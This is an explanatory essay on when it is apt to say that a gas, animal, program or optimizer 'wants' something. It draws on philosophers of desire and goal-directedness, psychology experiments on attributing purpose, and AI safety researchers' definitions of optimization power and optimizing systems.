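# When is it right to say that a gas, a microbe, a program or an optimizer "wants" something?

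## What "X wants Y" can mean

People often describe a thing by the end it moves towards. A physics teacher says that a gas wants to expand. A biologist says that a bacterium wants sugar or, more loosely, that evolution wants offspring. A programmer says that a program wants to finish its task. Philosophers call such talk teleological language, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal, and include "tries", "aims" and "in order to" in it. They call behaviour that fits such a description goal-directed, though they disagree about what else, if anything, the behaviour needs to qualify.

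"X wants Y" can express at least three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. This causes little trouble when X is a person, but when X is a gas, it is hard to tell which claim the speaker is making.

"X wants Y" may mean that X feels a desire for Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and her lack of it unpleasant, and her mind keeps going back to it. Some philosophers think desire consists entirely of feeling. Galen Strawson argued that a creature able to feel pleasure and displeasure, but with no disposition to act, would still desire whatever would please it. Hardly anyone who says that a gas wants to expand means that the gas feels a desire.

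Or the speaker may mean that the thing has an inner representation of the goal, a state that stands for the goal and helps to cause the behaviour but need not be conscious. Samir Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) describes one way this can work: the system represents the goal, compares it with its actual state, and changes its actual state. Evidence for such a representation has to come from experiments that distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Okasha reports a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward less attractive. If the rat presses as much as before, it is acting from habit. If it presses less, something in the rat was keeping track of what the lever was for, and Dickinson argues that this is true of rats.

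In the least demanding sense, "X wants Y" means that X will end up in state Y when placed in a certain situation. This describes only a pattern of behaviour, so it can be true or false whatever is inside X. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, calls this the behaviourist sense of wanting.

(English also has an older use of the verb, as in "the wheel wants greasing". Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, argues that this is what wanting always is: X wants Y when X lacks Y and needs it to be a good thing of its kind. A rusting gear wants oil and a thirsty geranium wants water, while a pebble wants nothing, since no pebble is a better pebble than another. Whatever the merits of that view for people, it yields no forecast. The gear wants oil and will sit there rusting. Someone who says that a gas wants to expand is telling the listener what the gas will do.)

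### The unless-prevented reading

One proposal is that "X wants Y" means only that X will bring about Y if nothing outside X prevents it. We call this the unless-prevented reading.

As it stands the definition has gaps. Suppose that a dog wants its dinner. The dog will not bring dinner about while it is asleep, or from a car park ten miles away, and nobody thinks that this refutes the claim. To get something that an observer could check, the speaker has to supply a set S of starting conditions and a list P of outside events that count as prevention. The reading then becomes a conditional:

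X wants Y, relative to a set of starting conditions S and a set of events P, when X brings about Y from every starting condition in S as long as no event in P occurs.

For the dog, S might cover every case in which it is awake, healthy, unfed since the morning and in the same house as a full bowl. P might hold a shut kitchen door, a leash, and a person who takes the bowl away. Now the sentence can turn out false. If the dog starts in S, nothing in P happens, and the bowl is still full at midnight, then the dog did not want its dinner in this sense. (A time limit belongs in the definition too. A forecast with no deadline can never fail.)

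The conditions that trigger a disposition and the things that can prevent it from showing both have to be listed before anyone looks at the result. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan makes the point about triggering conditions, in a debate over whether every human desire brings with it a disposition to act. If those conditions are broad enough, a person with the desire will always seem to have the disposition, because any failure to act can be explained by saying they weren't able to. A loose list of preventions creates the same problem. If the dog didn't eat, we can always say that something prevented it, so the claim that it wanted to eat is compatible with whatever it does.

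Suppose "X wants Y" means that if nothing prevents Y, Y happens. In mathematics, a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so if prevention always occurs, the claim is automatically true. A brick on the ground would then count as wanting to fly to the moon, because gravity always prevents it. To rule this out, prevention must sometimes be absent, or an experimenter must be able to remove it or at least work out from known laws what would happen without it. Without gravity, the brick would stay where it was, so the claim that it wants to fly to the moon is false.

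The outcome Y also has to be described specifically enough. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She stays where she is. Grant and Phillips-Brown hold that she does want to drink milk, but that her disposition covers only some ways of drinking it. If Y is "Millie drinks milk", the unless-prevented reading wrongly implies that she doesn't want to, since nothing prevents her from drinking the spoiled milk. If Y is "Millie drinks fresh milk", and S includes fresh milk within reach, the reading correctly implies that she wants to. People ordinarily describe goals less specifically than behaviour tracks them, so a test of the reading can fail merely because someone described the goal too loosely.

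### Russell and Stalnaker

Bertrand Russell made a closely similar proposal earlier, in a lecture in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He was arguing against the view that desire is an attitude towards something imagined. He pointed out that outside observers often judge what a person wants better than the person does, and that we can judge what animals want only from their actions. A hungry animal is restless, goes where it has often found food, sniffs, eats, and then perhaps lies down to sleep. Russell proposed calling this visible pattern "hunger", without reference to the animal's mind.

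He defines a behaviour-cycle as a series of an animal's voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. He calls the result that ends the cycle, normally with a period of quiet, its purpose, and says the animal desires that purpose while the cycle is under way.

Russell's definition already has an "unless" clause, but its list of interruptions differs from the one in the unless-prevented reading. A new behaviour-cycle can begin inside the animal, as when a stronger impulse takes over, and Russell lets this excuse a failure just as a fence would. He also singles out one of the many results an animal produces, the one that comes before it rests. A dog on its way to dinner scratches the floor and wakes the cat, but it lies down after eating.

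Russell meant his definitions to cover animals, including people. He remarked that one might say a river "desires" the sea, since its water keeps moving until it reaches either the sea or a hollow it could leave only by flowing uphill. He thought people don't say this because the laws of physics explain the water's movement, and that if they knew more about animals, they might stop attributing desires to them too. This suggests that people talk of desire when they can't explain a movement with physics. In his summary, however, Russell required that the special properties of nervous tissue help cause the movements. This excludes rivers, but it would also exclude bacteria and programs regardless of what they do.

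He also insisted that primitive desire involves no picture of the goal and is "a push, not a pull". Hunger is a discomfort that causes movements likely to end it, and a bird building its first nest has no idea of the chicks to come. What he called conscious desire adds a true belief about which state of affairs will end the discomfort. People can be mistaken about what they want because they can have false beliefs about what will end it.

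Robert Stalnaker's account, from his book *Inquiry* (1984), gives belief a much larger role. Under his definition, which the blog Atheist Ethicist quotes in *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), someone desires P when they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce P if their beliefs were true. Suppose a man walks north to buy bread because he believes the bakery is north of his house, but it is south. His walk would end at the bakery if his belief were true, so he wants bread on Stalnaker's account. He doesn't want it on the unless-prevented reading, because he never gets the bread even though nothing outside him blocks his way.

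This repair requires X to have beliefs. Humans meet that requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories of this family as the most widely held view of human desire. A gas has no beliefs, so the account either doesn't apply to it or reduces to the bare disposition.

Even for humans, adding belief to the account of wanting does not solve every problem. The philosopher Graham Oddie, quoted in the same blog post, imagines a man called Radioman, in whose brain a demon has put a chip. Whenever Radioman believes that he can turn on a radio within reach, he turns it on. He has exactly the disposition that Stalnaker describes, but it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on. Dennis Stampe gives a more ordinary example. A tennis player who believes that serving in a particular way will make her double fault may, out of nerves, serve that way. She does what she believes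 will cause a double fault, even though she very much wants to avoid one.

### Three difficulties

The unless-prevented reading admits too much. Nothing prevented a thing from doing what it in fact did, so any actual outcome can take the place of Y. Suppose an animal falls off a cliff, struggles all the way down, and lies still at the bottom. On this reading, it wanted to hit the ground, because nothing stopped it. Russell noticed this case because it has the restless movement and quiet end that his own definition requires. He excluded it for two reasons: the fall is mechanical (the animal's centre of gravity moves exactly as it would if the animal were dead), and animals that survive a fall tend not to repeat it. The unless-prevented reading includes neither reason. Worse, it implies that the animal also wanted to reach every height it passed on the way down, since nothing prevented that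 either.

Requiring Y to follow from a wide range of starting conditions helps somewhat. This rules out flukes but not falling, since unsupported animals reach the ground from all sorts of cliffs. Okasha concludes more generally that behaviour leaves the goal of a process heavily underdetermined, and he doubts that adding hypothetical behaviour will solve the problem.

The reading also wrongly excludes some wants. The man walking north for bread fails because of a false belief, and a swimmer who sets out for the far bank and tires halfway fails because of weakness. Both wanted something, and neither met an obstacle. Counting tiredness as a kind of prevention would include the swimmer, but the definition is limited to things outside X for a good reason. If inner shortcomings count, the brick wants to fly and only its lack of wings prevents it. It is hard to see how any list of preventions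 could include the swimmer and exclude the brick, because they differ in what they do on the way to failing, and the conditional covers only whether Y happens.

The same omission causes the remaining difficulty. Suppose a wind-up toy car and a dog start side by side at one end of a kitchen, with the car pointed at the dog's bowl. If the floor is clear, both reach the bowl, so by this definition both want to reach it. If a chair is in the way, the car presses against a chair leg with its wheels spinning, while the dog walks round. The chair prevents only the car from reaching the bowl, so "will get there if nothing prevents it" is still true of both. Someone deciding whether to leave a roast on the table would like to know which of the two is in the room, but the definition doesn't distinguish them.

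### Plasticity, persistence and the intentional stance

Philosophers of biology have terms for what the dog does and the car doesn't. Okasha takes two of them from Ernest Nagel, who in 1977 tried to define goal-directedness so that it would cover people, organisms without minds, and machines.

Plasticity means reaching the same outcome from different starting points and by different routes. The dog gets to the bowl whether it starts in the garden or upstairs, and whether it goes round the chair or under it. Plasticity is a matter of degree, and experimenters can measure it by varying the starting point and counting how often the system still reaches the outcome.

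A system shows persistence when it stays on course for an outcome despite disturbances, because changes inside it compensate for them. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. Sweating or drinking a litre of water disturbs it, and the body compensates. If an outside force happened to push the system back on course, that would not count as persistence.

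These two properties deal with the toy car but help less with the other difficulties. Nagel thought he needed another condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Okasha also objects that plenty of human action has neither property. People change their minds or give up at the first setback, and a man who abandons the violin after a month may still have wanted to play it. Okasha thinks human action counts as goal-directed because a representation of the goal causes it, and that this would be a better place to look for what goal-directed things have in common.

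The intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. In Okasha's summary, Dennett holds that it is a mistake to ask whether the behaviour *really* comes from belief-like and desire-like states, and that the only question is whether the stance is useful. The test is therefore how well the observer predicts the behaviour. Dennett was willing to apply the stance even to a thermostat.

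An observer can correctly predict where a thing will end up and still be wrong about how it gets there. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which hunt by making detours around obstacles. They seem to scan the ground before they set off, and they lose sight of the prey on the way. An observer who thinks the spider has a plan will correctly expect it to arrive. Experiments have shown, however, that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Explaining its route as the result of a plan is therefore false, and would lead a biologist to look for a planning ability that isn't there.

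### Why the word comes so easily

People use "wants" freely outside human affairs, even though the word is this slippery, and psychologists have long known how little it takes to prompt them. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. The figures were pieces of cardboard on a lit glass plate, and the experimenters moved them slightly between exposures. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

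The 34 women in the first group were told only to write down what happened in the film. One of them described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "He" near the end. The other 33 described the actions of living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 of the 34 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

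A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as persons and then answered questions about them. Thirty-five, or 97 per cent, used words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. These figures show how closely observers agree once they think of the shapes as people, but not whether they would do so without being told to. The evidence for the spontaneous habit comes from the first group, whose result was almost entirely one-sided. Still, the study used one film and one kind of viewer, and Heider and Simmel had laid out the film's movements as fights and chases. They admitted that they could not conveniently describe it themselves without a few "anthropomorphic" words.

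A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. The large triangle was a prisoner in one story and Man at odds with Fate in another. So what viewers saw depended on the order of events. Heider and Simmel also trace particular judgements to features of the motion. Sudden impacts suggested a fight, and two shapes that entered and left together suggested friends.

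Physical scientists are trained to reject explanations by purpose, such as that rain falls so that plants can grow. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked scientists from leading American universities, undergraduates, and members of the public of the same age as the scientists to judge explanations true or false, with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, all three groups accepted more unwarranted explanations by purpose. The scientists remained accurate on control items, so carelessness alone does not explain their errors. Overall they accepted fewer such explanations than the other groups, but in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars. Long education seems to weaken the habit, but education in physics seems to have no additional effect.

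Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that people explain things by purpose by default, and that training masks this tendency without removing it. That is a reasonable reading, but a hurried physicist who accepts that something happens "so that" something else can happen may take the words to mean only "with the result that". This replaces a claim about purpose with a claim about outcomes, much the same shift that the unless-prevented reading makes explicitly. Results from scientists at American universities also don't establish what people do everywhere. Rottman (2017) points out that a bias rooted in human nature should also appear in China, which has a very different religious and philosophical history, and says a growing body of research supports such a bias.

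Okasha uses findings like these to raise a more unsettling possibility. Biologists and philosophers who classify tadpole development, migration and temperature control together as goal-directed may be grouping them by a reaction that all three produce in a human observer. People would then be projecting the goal onto the process. The experiments alone can't establish this, because people who see purposes too readily will still be right some of the time. The women who watched the film backwards also told different stories from those who watched it forwards, so their attributions depended on something in the motion. But the moving shapes were pieces of cardboard, repositioned by hand between exposures, so motion can prompt people to attribute goals to objects that have none.

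## Expanding gas and rolling balls

An expanding gas is a good first test because physicists can explain everything it does without mentioning a goal. Imagine a sealed box divided by a thin partition, with 100 gas molecules in the left half and none in the right. When somebody pulls out the partition, the molecules spread throughout the box in a fraction of a second. Physicists call this free expansion because the gas has nothing to push against as it spreads.

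The molecules were already flying in all directions, at several hundred metres a second, before anyone removed the partition. A molecule that flew to the right used to hit the partition and bounce back, but now it keeps going. A molecule that flies to the left hits the left-hand wall, bounces back, and crosses the middle a moment later. Molecules that reach the right-hand wall also bounce, and some return to the left half.

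Suppose that every molecule crosses the middle at the same average rate k, whichever half it is in. At first there are 100 molecules on the left and none on the right, so all the crossings go to the right. When there are 70 on the left and 30 on the right, about seven molecules cross to the right for every three that cross back. At 50 and 50 the two flows balance. If D is the number on the left minus the number on the right, then on average

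D(t) = D(0) × e^(−2kt)

so the imbalance shrinks fastest when it is largest. A graph of D would look like the record of a device correcting an error by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and a set value drives a change that reduces the gap. But nothing in the box responds to D. A molecule on the left is as likely to cross when the right half is crowded as when it is empty. More molecules cross to the right only because there are more of them on the left to begin with.

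We can reach the same result by counting. Each of the 100 molecules can be in either half, so there are 2^100 possible arrangements, about 1.3 × 10^30. Once the gas has had time to mix, they are all equally likely. Only one has every molecule in the left half, so its probability is 2^−100, or about 8 in 10^31. If the gas changed to a new random arrangement a billion times a second, the average wait for that one would be about 40 trillion years. About 10^29 arrangements, or 8 per cent of the total, have exactly 50 molecules on each side, and about 96 per cent have between 40 and 60 on the left, so in most arrangements the gas is spread roughly evenly.

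(With real quantities of gas the result is far more lopsided. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and the share of them in the left half stays within one part in ten billion of a half for as long as anyone cares to watch.)

Pupils often give a different explanation. Science-Education-Research's *Learners' anthropomorphic thinking* lists the classroom remark that gas particles like to have a lot of space. If that meant that the molecules push one another apart, it would be wrong about most real gases, whose molecules attract one another slightly. A gas expands into a vacuum despite this attraction, but it cools a little because the molecules slow down as they separate.

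### What the gas passes and what it lacks

The gas easily satisfies the unless-prevented reading. Let Y be "between 40 and 60 molecules are in each half one second from now". Let S include every arrangement of the molecules in an open box at room temperature, and let P list partitions, pistons and freezing. Then the gas brings about Y from nearly every arrangement in S, as long as nothing in P happens.

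The qualifier "nearly everywhere" is needed partly because the split strays outside the 40-to-60 range about 4 per cent of the time. It is also needed because some arrangements lead away from an even spread. If someone could exactly reverse the velocity of every molecule half a second after the partition came out, all 100 molecules would retrace their paths into the left half, because the laws that govern the collisions work equally well backwards. This would happen even though nothing outside the gas was keeping it from spreading evenly. If someone turns a dog round on its way to dinner, it will turn back towards the bowl. The gas has no such tendency, and it usually spreads evenly only because an enormous number of arrangements lead to that result and a tiny number don't.

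The gas also shows some plasticity. It reaches the even spread from the left half, the right half or one corner, and no two molecules take the same route. If somebody puts the partition back with a pinhole in it, the gas leaks through. The gas also spreads evenly again after a piston has squeezed it into one end and withdrawn, which looks like persistence.

A partition with a hole in it turns gas molecules back but changes nothing else about how they move. If the hole takes up a hundredth of the partition's area, about one in a hundred of the molecules that strike the partition gets through, and that rate is the same for the first thousand collisions as for the last thousand. If the hole is moved to the far corner, a molecule that hits the solid part bounces off exactly as it did before. A dog behind a fence with a gap, by contrast, runs along the fence until it finds the gap, and on the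 second day it probably goes straight there. The fence changes what the dog does in a way that makes the dog more likely to get through, and this kind of change is missing in the gas.

### Romeo and the iron filings

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), used a similar contrast to distinguish behaviour with a mind behind it from mere mechanism. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stay pressed against the card, though they could reach the magnet by going round the edge. Air bubbles rise through a pail of water, and a poet might say that they long to rejoin the atmosphere. But if somebody holds an upturned jar of water over them, they lodge at the top of the jar, though they could escape by going down and round the rim.

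James wrote that Romeo wants Juliet as iron filings want a magnet, and that he moves toward her in as straight a line if nothing is in the way. If a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way. For the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He also described a frog that swims straight up from the bottom of a pail when it needs air. If a jar is placed over it, the frog doesn't keep its nose pressed against the glass, but explores until it finds its way down and around the rim.

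This test handles the filings and the bubbles well, but the gas is harder. James's filings fail because they follow a fixed path, which gas molecules don't. Given time, some of the molecules will get round the obstacle if there is any way to do so, so the test must require more than getting past it.

Unlike the gas, the frog explores only when something blocks its way. It swims straight up until the glass stops it, then searches until its nose reaches the air. Gas molecules wander just as much without an obstacle as with one, and they keep wandering after they escape, so some of them go back in. An observer applying James's test to something that moves at random therefore has to run the test both with and without the obstacle, and compare the movements as well as the results.

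### Counting in bits

There is a way to put a number on how much a process has achieved. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all the possible states of a situation from best to worst, by some preference ordering, and then counting how many are at least as good as the one that came about. The smaller their share of the total, the harder it would be to do as well by luck. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, expresses this as a number of bits:

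optimization power = −log₂ (states at least as good as the outcome ÷ all states)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates the formula with a case in which someone achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one achieved, so the share is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves that share, so an outcome so good that only one in a million matches it scores 19.9 bits.

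Now apply this to the 100 molecules. Suppose first that the preference ordering puts every split between 40 and 60 at the top. The gas reaches the top, but 96 per cent of all arrangements are up there with it, so the score is about 0.05 bits. Suppose instead that the ordering ranks arrangements by how many molecules are in the left half. Then:

| Outcome | Share of arrangements at least as good | Bits |
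| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 60 on the left | 2.8 per cent | 5.1 |
| At least 70 on the left | 4 in 100,000 | 14.6 |
| All 100 on the left | 8 in 10^31 | 100 |

A pump that got every molecule into the left half would score 100 bits, while the gas left to itself would score almost nothing. This fits the intuition that the pump does something, whereas the gas's expansion merely happens. The unless-prevented reading misses this difference. An outcome that was overwhelmingly likely anyway will come about unless something prevents it, so a system can satisfy the conditional without achieving anything.

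However, the number depends on two choices, one of which is the preference ordering. Each exact arrangement of molecules on the left and right has the same 2^−100 chance. If an observer looks at the gas and then ranks the arrangement they saw at the top, any such gas scores 100 bits. The animal that fell off the cliff raised the same problem, so the observer has to choose the ordering before looking.

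The other choice is the set of states and how to weigh them. *How to measure optimisation power* says the definition isn't fully rigorous, since it is unclear what a million random tries would consist of. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. This choice hardly matters for the gas but matters a great deal for a ball rolling downhill.

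Suppose a valley is 100 metres across and a ball comes to rest within five centimetres of the lowest point. If every position in the valley counts equally, the ball has ended up in a particular thousandth of the valley, which scores about 10 bits. That is more than the score for getting 60 of the 100 molecules to one side. But if the default is how balls normally move in valleys, the ball was always going to end up there and scores roughly zero.

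A physicist would also get zero, but by counting the arrangements of the soil as well as the ball. As the ball rolls, friction turns its energy into heat, which the soil's molecules can share in many ways. For a one-kilogram ball that drops ten metres, the heat multiplies the number of arrangements by about 2 to the power of 3 × 10^22. The ball's settling in one spot divides that number by only a thousand, which is negligible in comparison. Nearly all the arrangements of ball and soil together therefore have the ball at the bottom of a valley, just as nearly all the arrangements of a gas have it evenly spread.

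### A ball in a valley

Even so, the ball, unlike the gas, ends up in one small place out of many, and if someone kicks it up the slope, it comes back. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, built a definition on this property in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He calls something an optimizing system when it tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

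Where Yudkowsky asks how improbable the result was, Flint asks how much interference the system can absorb. And Flint applies the term to the whole arrangement. The optimizing system is the ball together with the valley, or a team of builders together with their bricks, food and blueprints. He gives these verdicts on some simple cases:

| System | Target | After a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
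| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving billiard balls | One resting pattern | They stop in a different pattern | No |
| Satellite | Its present orbit | It stays in the new orbit | No |
| Ball in a valley | The bottom | It rolls back down | Yes, weakly |
| Ball, valley and a robot programmed to get the ball down | The bottom | The robot also lifts the ball over barriers | Yes, more strongly |
| Tree in fertile soil | A full-grown tree | It regrows, even from a stump | Yes |

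The gas fails, or nearly fails, to count as an optimizing system because its target is almost as large as its basin. In the box of 100 molecules, the target takes up 96 per cent of the basin, which is why the gas scored only 0.05 bits. Flint applies the same reasoning to the universe as a whole, which is evolving towards maximum disorder. Almost all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target is about as large as the basin. He concludes that the universe isn't an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

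His clearest example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly changes x to reduce (x² − 2)². The slope of that expression is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x. From a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses gradually rise towards 1.41421. If somebody overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the guesses gradually fall to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

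The basin here is wide, but it leaves out some of the numbers the computer can store, all of which Flint includes. If the first guess is 0, the slope is zero and the program stops at once. If it is −1, the program heads for minus the square root of two. If it is 100, the first step overshoots to about −3,900, the next overshoots further, and the numbers grow without limit. Flint himself stresses that every basin has a limited extent.

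He also compares optimizing systems by their retargetability, which bears directly on the word "wants". A system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells in the robot could make it send the ball to the top of the hill, but without a robot, somebody would have to move the hill to send the ball somewhere else. The tree is in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would require making the same change to the genes in all of its cells.

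"The ball wants to reach the bottom" makes the ball the subject, but the shape of the valley determines where the ball goes. The same ball would roll off the edge of a dome. Flint thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part of a system does the optimizing. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, had asked whether a man's liver is an optimizer for money, since he couldn't earn any without it. Flint answers that this is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint may be right about trees and livers, but a speaker who uses "wants" has already picked out a part, and for the ball it is the wrong part.

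### Attractors, single steps and bottle caps

A reviewer commenting on Flint's post objects that the definition adds nothing to the old idea of an attractor, which in the mathematics of dynamical systems is a set of states that draws in everything nearby. The reviewer considers the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance must still end up at the target. Flint had acknowledged the connection with attractors. But the reviewer objects that attractors are everywhere, and warns that a study of the dangers of "optimization" in this sense would have to include pandemics and global warming.

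Flint's own billiard table supports the objection. It fails his definition of an optimizing system if the target is one particular resting pattern, but literally meets it if the target is "all the balls are at rest". Friction brings the balls to rest from any starting state and does so again after someone pushes one, and motionless states are a tiny part of all the table's possible states. Anything with friction would count as an optimizing system if an observer chose a suitable target.

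The reviewer proposes that an agent must also be able to learn. An agent can steer towards an outcome in a class of different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The ball reaches the bottom only in worlds where it has a smooth slope under it.

The definition also leaves out systems that find the right answer in one step. A program that needs the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10 can use a textbook formula to get x = 3 immediately. It has solved an optimization problem, just like the program that approaches the square root of two step by step, and it has done so faster. But nobody can disturb it on the way to the answer, because there are no intermediate steps, and if somebody overwrites the answer afterwards, it stays wrong. Flint could reply that a computer that reran the formula every second would recover. It would, but the repetition is what would make it an optimizing system,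 and the formula finds the answer without being repeated. The ability to find a good outcome is therefore separate from robustness to disturbance, which the definition is based on.

Filan's best-known example is a bottle cap. It keeps water in a bottle, where the molecules have far fewer possible arrangements than they would if they could also be outside. Under some definitions of optimization, the cap would therefore be an optimizer, which is absurd. Flint replies that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and that a molecule placed outside would not go back in.

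This answers the example as Filan gave it, but the answer again depends on how the system is described. If someone shakes the half-full bottle and puts it down, the water settles into a flat layer at the bottom from every sloshing state, and it settles again after another shake. Described this way, the bottle, cap and water have a small target, a wide basin and a tolerance for disturbance. So the definition excludes the bottle under one description and may admit it under another. A defender could accept this and say that the water is a weak optimizing system, like the ball. But Filan's example was worth answering because such results seemed absurd, so it would then be hard to say what the definition is useful for ruling out.

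### The marble and the ravine

Nagel's plasticity and persistence run into a similar problem. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, point to a consequence of views like his, that every process which restores an equilibrium would have to count as goal-directed. The marble in a bowl is such a process, since it rolls back after a nudge. (The biologist Ernst Mayr, with whom Nagel disagreed, would have excluded the marble because it follows no program.)

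Nagel answered with a condition he took from the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. The variable that a disturbance changes and the variable that compensates for it must be orthogonal, meaning that the value of one at a given moment doesn't determine the value of the other. The marble fails this condition because its position in the bowl determines the force pushing it back. If a marble of weight W sits a small distance x from the centre of a round bowl of radius R, the force towards the centre is about W × x/R. When the marble is one centimetre off centre in a bowl with a ten-centimetre radius, the force is about a tenth of its weight, and nobody can change that force without moving the marble or replacing the bowl.

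By contrast, when the water content of human blood drops, the body makes the kidneys pass less water. But the laws of physics allow any water content to occur with any rate of output. A drug, for example, could hold the rate steady while the blood lost water. Only a mechanism in the body links the two, and Nagel wanted the condition to pick out that kind of mechanism.

Like the marble, the gas fails the test for wanting something. If 70 molecules are on the left and 30 are on the right, the difference in numbers is enough to explain the net flow to the right.

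A critic can reply that a body is a physical system too. Given how a healthy body works, its water content determines what its kidneys will do next, just as the marble's position determines the force on it. If we may imagine the body wired differently, why not the bowl shaped differently? The condition needs a principled way to decide which facts to hold fixed and which to vary. Holding only the laws of nature fixed won't work, because no law of nature makes a bowl round. Still, the condition points to a relevant difference. In the blood, one part of the system changes its activity to make up for a change in another part, whereas the marble has no second part that could do more or less than it does.

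Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the requirement in terms of behaviour instead. In *The Road to Wanting* (2025), a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that a physicist might say in passing that a rock "wants" to be closer to the centre of the Earth, but they deny that the rock does anything wantlike. It would be different if an object rolling down a mountain kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines high on the slope, until it reached the bottom.

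A real rock can get past some obstacles. If it has rolled down ten metres without losing much speed, it will carry on over a three-metre hump. It doesn't need to steer to do this, because it has kept some of the energy of its fall. But it can never climb higher than where it started, and once it has come to rest in a ravine, it will not go up one metre in order to go down a hundred. The object Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would avoid the ravine before falling in, so it would need some way of responding to ground it hasn't reached.

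Anyone who takes "the rock wants to be lower" seriously should predict that the rock will end up at the foot of the mountain, while someone who knows about gravity and friction will predict that it stops in the first deep hollow below where it started.

### Does light choose the quickest path?

Some laws of physics look as though they were about goals. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat showed that a ray of light which passes from air into water takes the quickest route between its two ends. Light travels about 1.33 times faster in air than in water, so the quickest route isn't a straight line. Like a lifeguard who runs along the beach before diving in, the ray covers extra distance in air to save distance in water. Working out the route that takes the least time gives the rule

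sin(angle in air) = 1.33 × sin(angle in water)

with both angles measured from a line straight down through the surface. A ray that comes in at 45 degrees continues at 32.

Fermat's rule can be derived from what happens at the water's surface, without reference to where the ray ends up. Light is a wave, and when a wave meets the water at a slant, one side enters first and slows down while the other side is still moving fast. This turns the wave by exactly the angle that Fermat's rule requires, so the light doesn't need to know in advance which way will be quicker.

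To describe light as having a goal, someone also has to specify both ends of its route. A lamp above a pond shines in all directions, and a fish in the pond receives whichever ray leads to it. If the fish moves, a different ray reaches it, and no ray bends to follow it. James's test gives the same result. If someone holds a card across the quickest path, the card casts a shadow on the fish, and the light doesn't take the second-quickest path instead.

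Light doesn't always take the quickest path. It follows a path where a slight change of route makes almost no difference to the time, and with some curved mirrors that path is slower than the ones on either side of it. If we explained the path by what light wants, we would have to say that a ray reflected from such a mirror wants the slowest of the nearby routes. The principle of least action covers thrown balls and planets, and its name is inexact in the same way. A ball's action is its energy of motion minus its energy of height at each moment, added up over the flight. A slight change to the ball's actual path makes almost no difference to this total. Newton's laws, which work from one moment to the next, give the same path.

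Beni and Friston allow that following a path of least action involves some goal-directedness. They reserve the human kind for systems that can model the consequences of their own actions, so people can have goals of this kind but the weather can't. The weaker sense of "goal" doesn't distinguish the wind-up car from the dog, though, because both follow paths of least action.

### What chemists mean by "in order to"

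Scientists still describe gases, marbles and light in terms of goals, which is odd if these descriptions add nothing true about what moves them. Birch (2012), in *Robust Processes and Teleological Language*, found goal descriptions in standard chemistry textbooks. He quotes one that explains that certain groups of atoms move within a molecule "in order to make a carbocation more stable". No chemist thinks that a carbocation, a positively charged molecule built around carbon, has goals.

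Birch's account of such phrases also starts with a ball. Somebody drops a ball on a smooth landscape with a hollow in the centre, doesn't see where it lands, and later finds it in the hollow. We can still explain why it is there by showing that it would have ended up there from almost anywhere. Chemists usually can't follow the history of a single molecule either, but they can calculate the energy of each possible shape and show that most starting shapes lead to the same low-energy one.

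According to Birch, "in order to become more stable" is shorthand for this kind of explanation. It conveys more than "the new shape is stable" because it adds that the pull towards lower energy drove the whole change and that the starting point hardly mattered. Some listeners may think the molecule is looking for something, but chemists evidently think the brevity is worth that risk.

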